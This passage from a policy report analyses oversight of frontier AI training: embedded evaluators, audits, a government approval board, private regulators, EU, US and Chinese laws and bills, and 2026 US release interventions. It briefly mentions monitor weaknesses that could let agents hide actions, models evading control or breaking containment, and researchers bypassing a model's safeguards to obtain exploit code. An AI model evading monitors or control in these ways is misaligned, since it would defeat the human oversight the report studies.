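| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, from October | Models, safety practices and risk management, with tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its own assessments; Anthropic may ask for narrow redactions, which METR may describe |
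| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert controls in training, tests or internal use | Public reports, including the limits of its access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training | Findings for the company and the public |

METR will also make two assessments concerning OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

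The summer trial is the best evidence that outsiders can add knowledge. In three weeks, two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Their public summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. A developer could complete a pre-training run in that time, so a warning that took as long would often come too late to affect the decision.

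The access OpenAI gives its four assessors varies a good deal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

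METR's access at Anthropic is broader, but six people can read only a small part of what a frontier laboratory produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects such a team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up. Redactions also limit what the public learns, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

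These are all rights to look and, within limits, to publish. Whether a right to refuse runs would add much depends on how likely a bad run is to cause disaster. Suppose an evaluator warns about 80% of bad runs and, mistakenly, about 10% of good ones, the same error rates as the regulator in the earlier example. The developer heeds half the warnings about bad runs and, because it sometimes knows better, only a fifth of those about good ones. It therefore goes ahead with 98% of good runs and 60% of bad ones. As before, nine runs in ten are good and worth $9 billion each to society, while a bad run costs society $9 billion if its chance of disaster is 1% and $89 billion if it is 5%. At 1%, society's average gain per proposed run is 0.9 × 0.98 × 9 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 9 = $7.4 billion. Letting the evaluator refuse runs would lower this to $7.1 billion, because some of its mistakes would then block good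 runs. At 5%, letting the evaluator refuse runs would raise the average gain from $2.6 billion to $5.5 billion.

### Auditors, board committees and safety cases

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord mainly adds more companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, which compete with the two that had already promised embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, and the developers still have considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

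An auditor of internal controls can find that a company follows its own rules without judging whether those rules are strict enough. A developer whose policy permits training whenever a rival is close behind could pass the audit and still start a very dangerous run. The board committee could do more if it had the power to refuse a run and received the auditor's findings directly. But its members would still belong to the company's own board, and they would usually owe duties to shareholders unless they had terms like those at OpenAI.

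OpenAI also called in September for developers to make a safety case before frontier training. The developer would have to show that the final run is safe enough before paying for it, so a refusal would still save that money. If only management judges the safety case, the main benefit is a written record that others can later compare with what happened. An outside body that could reject the safety case would hold an approval right over the run and would use the safety case to decide.

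It is hard to decide how strong a safety case must be. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts AI with nuclear power, where US reactor designers must show that the expected frequency of a large-scale core meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Existing AI frameworks set no comparable number, and nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a developer that strictly required a full safety case would probably have to pause. A looser standard would let training continue despite known gaps in the safety case, and the body judging it would have to decide how large a gap to accept.

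### A board that approves each increase in scale

Hastings-Woodhouse's own design is for a US government project that has taken over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The paper takes no position on whether such a takeover would be wise. An act of Congress would give the project's civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse training a large model at a new compute threshold and using a trained model inside the project for specified kinds of research.

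The technical staff would present a safety case for each large model before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal use, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. A simple majority could settle smaller, reversible matters, such as a new testing method. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors, which is much more than OpenAI's assessors have.

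Any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately through a designated contact, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. The President could also order an immediate halt.

How often the board votes depends on the spacing of the compute thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't fix the spacing, but notes that company frameworks called for new tests after every twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind) increase in effective computation, which also counts improvements in method. If effective computation grew a hundredfold, the project would cross six thresholds at OpenAI's spacing, three at Anthropic's and two at Google DeepMind's. Wider spacing saves effort but allows a larger increase,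 with less predictable results, between votes.

The AI board's members could be appointed like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can be from one party. Suppose the AI board also had five members, needed four votes to approve a run, and each member judged independently with the error rates used above. It would approve 92% of good runs and 0.7% of bad ones, for an average gain of $7.4 billion whether a bad run had a 1% or a 5% chance of disaster. Requiring two votes out of three gave $7.8 billion at 1% and $6.9 billion at 5%, so the four-vote rule is better at the higher risk. If the votes at the four checkpoints were also independent, only 71% of good runs would pass them all. In practice, members would probably repeat most of their earlier judgements, so the share would be higher.

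The government project would have an advantage over private developers, since no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring its pause thresholds. But the government would then be the developer, and its main reason for starting the project would probably be to get ahead of its adversaries. A President who wanted to go faster would also nominate the board members who have the power to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others, but concedes that concern about adversaries could still affect how much risk the members accept.

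### Private regulators and what to pay them for

The other design replaces a single board with competing private regulators. The government sets safety targets and licenses the regulators, and AI companies must hire one to show that they meet the targets. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a model of this market to work out how the government should pay the regulators. They build on the race between careful and careless developers in *To regulate or not*, and add a regulator that moves first:

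1. The regulator chooses whether to pay for good tools and staff. If it does, it often detects unsafe work. If it doesn't, it detects none.
2. The companies see that choice and then decide whether to develop safely.
3. If a regulator catches a company being unsafe, the company has to slow down.

One way to pay a regulator is to offer a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. The other, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, is to pay it every time unless it misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

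For example, suppose the payment is 2 per company, and good tools and staff cost 1 and give a detection rate of 80%. Assume for now that the government notices every miss.

| How companies behave | Regulator's quality | Regulator's gain from bounties | Regulator's gain from vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is good | High | −1 | 1 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | Low | 0 | 0 |
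| Always unsafe | High | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | Low | 0 | 0 |

Good regulators profit from the bounty only if they fail to deter anyone. If a good regulator makes companies behave safely, it catches nobody and loses money, so it cuts its spending and the companies become unsafe again. Vigilant incentives pay for deterrence, so a regulator does better by being good.

Bova and colleagues advise against very generous payments unless an accident would do great harm to outsiders, because more vigilant regulators also slow companies down when the risk is low. They find that when the risks are uncertain, private regulators are better than direct government regulation at balancing this error against failing to slow companies down when the risk is high.

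The government still has to discover what the regulators missed. In the example, a good regulator earns 1. If the government discovers a share m of misses, a bad regulator earns 2 × (1 − m) from unsafe companies, which is more than 1 whenever m is below 50%. A dangerous training run might show no sign of trouble for years, so m could be low. Planted flaws like those Pistillo and colleagues propose would help, because the government would know whenever a regulator missed one.

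Bova and colleagues model a market with 50 regulators and 50 companies, many more than frontier AI is likely to have. Their model also assigns each company a regulator, so it leaves out the danger that a developer will hire the most lenient one. A government could reduce that danger by assigning regulators itself.

### Independence, knowledge and money

An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to learn about a run, which may give the developer influence over the evaluator. Payment is the most obvious source of influence. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic itself holds that an evaluator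 should have no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could lose a good deal if a finding damaged their joint business.

Non-profits that use their own money avoid this conflict but can afford fewer people. Anthropic has discussed this arrangement with some of them. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their training computation, and for an outside body to use the fund to hire evaluators and assign them to runs. Developers would still pay for the evaluations, but they couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks don't choose their examiners.

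People who know enough to judge a frontier run are also scarce, and many of them have worked for a developer or might want to. CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators will take secrets to a rival. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, which should protect independence and secrets but may discourage some qualified people from applying.

This shortage means that the same few organisations may supply several of the supposedly separate checks. METR is evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting members of the government project's board from METR and Redwood. If METR misjudged a danger, its mistake could affect the evaluations at both companies and the board's vote. Dividing the work among more organisations would lower that risk, but each would probably see less of any one run.

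## What laws and bills let governments decide about training

Laws bind developers more firmly than their own safety promises, which they can rewrite. The main AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China either require developers to disclose information or restrict which models reach the public. None requires permission to start a training run. Some bills in the US Congress go further. One would let the government halt a run, and another would probably require permission to begin one.

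### Laws already enacted

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model's training compute passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before pre-training starts, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the developer can challenge that in the EU's courts. The Act generally excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has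 no express power to halt a run. A developer might still train a different model to avoid losing European sales, but any loss would come after it had paid for training.

In the United States, the states acted first. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can seek fines for violations, but the developer still decides what to train. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 share these core duties, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the think tank CSIS.

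In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A federal executive order of October 2023 required developers to report planned and current runs above 10²⁶ operations, along with their safety test results. The order gave the government no power to refuse a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

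China requires something close to approval before release. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment covers political and other prohibited content as well as security. The rules exempt research and development that the company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. But they set standards for training data, which a developer planning a public service has to consider before training.

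### The FRONTIER Act: a stop order from the Commerce Department

The leading bipartisan bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are its main sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning and other later training. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would work as follows:

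1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To keep the suspension in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
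4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

Until there is a final order, courts could hear only claims that the law is unconstitutional. Anyone who broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they did so wilfully. The prison term matters because the penalty alone may be too small, since at the hypothetical delay cost of $0.5 billion a month used earlier, obeying an order would cost about $17 million a day, more than the maximum penalty.

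The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

This threshold does little to separate good runs from bad ones. In the earlier example, a run with a 0.1% chance of disaster and a run with a 1% chance could both do $2,000 billion of damage, so both meet the $1 billion threshold. The Secretary would have to distinguish them by deciding whether the risk is "material" and "imminent", and the bill gives no probability for either term. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending *risk*, so the Secretary could argue that a run about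 to start qualifies even if any harm is a year away. A developer would presumably argue that the harm itself must be close.

The wording also leaves some doubt about a model's first training run. The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold and is available or in use. A developer could claim that an unfinished model isn't yet a frontier model. A court might well reject this, since the bill expressly covers development. Congress could still remove the doubt by adding models in training to the definition.

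One clause bars a large developer from developing a frontier model unless it files a yearly statement and pays a fee. This resembles a licence to train, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because a run is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside assessor with access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, similar to the cost-benefit test in the earlier examples. The assessor would recommend changes, and the developer would have to reply within 14 days. An unfavorable assessment wouldn't itself stop a run, though later regulations could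 make some changes compulsory. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use other laws for that purpose, as it arguably did with export controls in June 2026. LawAI, a legal think tank, calls that use a "de facto licensing regime". The bill would also block new state duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

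### The Sanders–Casar bill: permission to train or to deploy?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Work on other advanced AI would have to pause until the department had rules in place.

Press accounts differ on what would happen after the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, mentions federal approval only for deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes permits to work on advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would require both authorisation to develop or distribute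 an advanced model and approval before deployment.

The first two accounts are compatible if each describes half of the scheme. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes rules and model reviews for both development and deployment, and monitoring at every stage. The bill therefore probably requires permission twice, once for development and once for deployment. It is less clear whether one authorisation would cover all of a developer's training runs or whether each run would need its own. A developer with one lasting authorisation could plan several models, while one that needed a new authorisation for each run would risk a refusal each time.

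The ban itself might also affect training. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already meet this definition. Because the limit is unclear and violations carry prison terms of up to 20 years, developers would probably avoid training systems anywhere near it.

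Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in Energy Department testing, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model files on request.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model that poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. No other federal agency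 or official could suspend a model.

Much of the criticism was about the size of these numbers. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't act against a model likely to kill only a few people, and that the draft ignores AI-powered fraud. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, and *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the draft's thresholds mirror California's laws. The FRONTIER Act covers a wider range of causes than the draft, though, including large thefts by deception that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight.

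The bigger difference is that under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce can halt a run and defend its decision later, whereas under Anthropic's draft it must persuade a judge before halting one. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the draft makes this very hard. Commerce would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge wouldn't defer to its view. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

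Requiring a judge's agreement does reduce the number of good runs stopped by mistake. Under the earlier stop order, a regulator stops 80% of bad runs and 10% of good ones after $6 billion has been spent. If a judge with the same error rates must independently agree, they stop 64% of bad runs and only 1% of good ones. When a bad run has a 1% chance of disaster, society's average gain per proposed run rises from $6.1 billion to $7.3 billion. At a 5% chance, it falls slightly, from $4.5 billion to $4.4 billion. This calculation is biased towards the draft because it assumes that the court takes no time and that the rules for the judge favour neither side. Delay matters most for the sudden disasters that these bills concern.

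Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and rulemaking. He saw a case for limiting those powers if one distrusts the executive branch, since a president could use them against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock thought the draft's provisions on evaluators' access were better, but he criticised the lack of licensing because developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, who would compete to offer the least demanding review.

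Calvin also objected that the draft would stop states from suspending models to protect their residents. State courts have general powers to order a defendant to stop dangerous conduct, which matter more while there is no federal AI law. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards are in place, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed overriding state law without a strong federal law to replace it.

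Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. He promised to revise the wording on state law, reconsider the risk thresholds and propose requirements for evaluators, including ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient ones. He defended the role of the courts by comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but accepted that the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also pointed out that the draft lets a court halt internal use and requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems. These provisions partly address Mowshowitz's complaint that July's attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything under the draft.

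David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, made the opposite criticism, that the draft's lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups (*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов*, 2026). The June framework behind the draft makes this unlikely. Anthropic (2026) proposes there to cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development.

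Anthropic had not released a final text of its proposed AI safety bill by 22 October. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), published by the law firm Baker Botts on 5 November, still described an early, private draft.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Decision and stage | Standard | Who may appeal | Training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Notice of large models; Commission can restrict or recall a model | For ordering safeguards, serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Developer, in EU courts | Notice can precede training; orders concern the market |
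| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer decides, but publishes its safety plan and reports incidents | Whether it met its duties | Developer can contest fines in court | Disclosure only |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027); Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Same core duties as California | Whether it met its duties | Developer can contest penalties in court | Mainly disclosure |
| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Assessment and filing before a public launch | Security and content rules | Company, under general administrative law | Release, with some rules on training data |
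| US reporting duty of 2023 (revoked) | Notice of planned and current runs | More than 10²⁶ operations | No refusal to appeal against | Training, but notice only |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce can stop development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer, at a Commerce hearing and then in federal court | Both |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Pause, then probably authorisation to develop and approval to deploy | Rules the new department would write; total ban on superintelligence | Sponsors' summary names no appeal | Probably both |
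| Anthropic's draft (unintroduced) | Judge can suspend a model at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Judge rules first; ordinary appeals presumably follow | Release and internal use; also development, by Calvin's account |

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Congress can regulate training under its power over interstate commerce, because frontier developers buy chips and sell services across the country. The Constitution mainly limits how a licensing system can work.

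The effect of the First Amendment is the hardest to predict. Courts presume that the government acts unlawfully when it makes people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a court. A federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to export licences for encryption software in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), because programmers use source code to express ideas, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

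Training a model is less like speech than publishing source code is. A limit on computation applies regardless of what the training data contains, and under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) courts can uphold rules on conduct that affect speech only incidentally. A regulator would face a much stricter test if it refused a run because of the opinions a model might express, and it might also face one if it banned a developer from publishing a model's files. Licensing training may therefore be easier to defend in court than licensing release, even though it intervenes earlier.

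A developer is also entitled to a fair procedure. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), after the city seized food it considered rotten, the Supreme Court accepted that the government can act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards. This supports the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders. The 45 days without ordinary court review are more open to challenge, because the Secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing. At $0.5 billion a month, a 45-day delay would cost the developer $0.75 billion.

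The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. When a rule only restricts property, courts consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the nature of the government's action. A developer refused permission before spending anything has a weak claim. The claim is stronger if the government stops a run after the developer has spent $6 billion, especially if the rules changed in the meantime. Publishing criteria in advance would therefore protect both the government and the developer, and would also help with trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's secret data as property but rejected its claim for data it had submitted knowing how the government might use it.

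Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that businesses can usually ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for records before they comply, though the rule is looser for closely regulated industries. According to Wilkins, the Sanders–Casar bill would give the new department complete access to a developer's digital and physical infrastructure. That provision would probably face a legal challenge without some procedure for contesting searches. Bullock saw a Fourth Amendment problem even in the access that Anthropic's draft would give evaluators.

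Congress must also be reasonably specific. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have expected clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic importance, so a regulator would struggle to base a training licence on an old, general statute. Congress can solve this by expressly creating the licence, but it must still give the agency a principle to follow. Wilkins reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would leave the definition of "advanced" AI entirely to the secretary. Courts have tolerated very broad principles for decades, but a definition tied to catastrophic risk would be legally safer.

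### Two bills under the earlier tests

The FRONTIER Act would stop runs that look dangerous, while the Sanders–Casar bill would probably hold back every advanced run until an official approved it. The comparison below is an analysis based on the earlier examples, with invented numbers.

Once its department is working, the Sanders–Casar bill has better timing than the FRONTIER Act, because a refusal would come before the developer had spent most of the money. But during the bill's initial pause, developers would still owe payments on long contracts for chips and power. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require officials to examine a run before the developer pays for it. A provisional order followed by one final order would delay a run by up to 135 days, at a cost of about $2.25 billion. That is painful for a developer expecting to gain $5.9 billion, but the risk of such a delay probably wouldn't deter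 many runs if these orders were rare.

Neither bill fully solves the problem of getting regulators the information they need. The FRONTIER Act's assessors could see a great deal, but they would have to report only every six months unless they found something urgent. Pre-training can take as little as five weeks, so a whole run could fit between two reports. The yearly statement doesn't cover planned runs, and adding them would be a simple improvement. The new department under the Sanders–Casar bill would have wider access and could ask questions before training, but at that stage it would be judging forecasts.

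The two bills would also tend to lead to opposite errors. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent risk, so suppose Commerce stops only 30% of bad runs and 1% of good ones, after $6 billion has been spent. The approval figures below come from the earlier comparison of legal instruments, as does the mix of nine good runs to one bad. The table shows society's average gain per proposed run.

| Arrangement | Bad run has a 1% chance of disaster | Bad run has a 5% chance |
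|---|---|---|
| Rarely used stop order | $7.2bn | $1.6bn |
| Approval, with every application answered | $7.1bn | $5.5bn |
| Approval, with 30% of applications unanswered | $5.0bn | $3.9bn |
| Pause on all runs | 0 | 0 |

If the department answers every application, requiring approval becomes the better choice once a bad run's chance of causing disaster exceeds about 1%. If it leaves 30% of applications unanswered, the threshold rises to about 2.9%. The case for the Sanders–Casar bill therefore depends a good deal on staffing and deadlines. It would help to let applicants go to court if the department misses a deadline.

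The pause does poorly in the table and would beat the stop order only if a bad run's chance of disaster were above about 6%. But the table counts paused runs as lost forever and leaves out anything people might learn about safety in the meantime. It also caps the damage at $2,000 billion, while many of the bill's supporters fear human extinction. Someone who shares that fear could reasonably prefer the pause at a much lower probability.

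### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump has resisted binding rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Any law that lets the government stop training will therefore need his signature or many Republican votes.

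Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Sanders–Casar bill had become law by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't backed the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

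The Sanders–Casar bill has attracted more attention since the election. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the Democratic agenda, but Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support the bill. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to help write its own legislation.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, which relays a Punchbowl report. Anthropic reportedly wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the company's preference for narrow emergency powers.

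The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement in early December on which core ideas could become law. The leading proposals include safety standards, ongoing independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Some lawmakers also want developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Lawmakers disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones. New York's RAISE Act will take effect two days before the new Congress begins.

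## How the United States government controlled model releases in 2026

While Congress debated who should decide about training, the Trump administration was already influencing when developers released new models to customers. These interventions are the closest thing to a test of outside control over frontier AI, but none required permission for a training run, and officials stepped in only after each developer had paid for its model.

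### From 2 June to 9 July

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the trusted partners would get access first.

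Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of what followed, reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after officials learned of this, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

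On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. As Spencer Fane points out, Commerce's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

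Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it called the limited preview a "short-term step" and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

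### After the summer

In early August an official said the voluntary framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House didn't publish it. Conner noted on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still secret, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or who had seen it.

By late September 2026, the administration was emphasising self-policing. In a voluntary accord on 29 September, six companies promised internal controls to monitor models during training as well as after release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

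On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. The accord therefore covers training, but the developers still make the decisions about it.

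### Legal power and pressure

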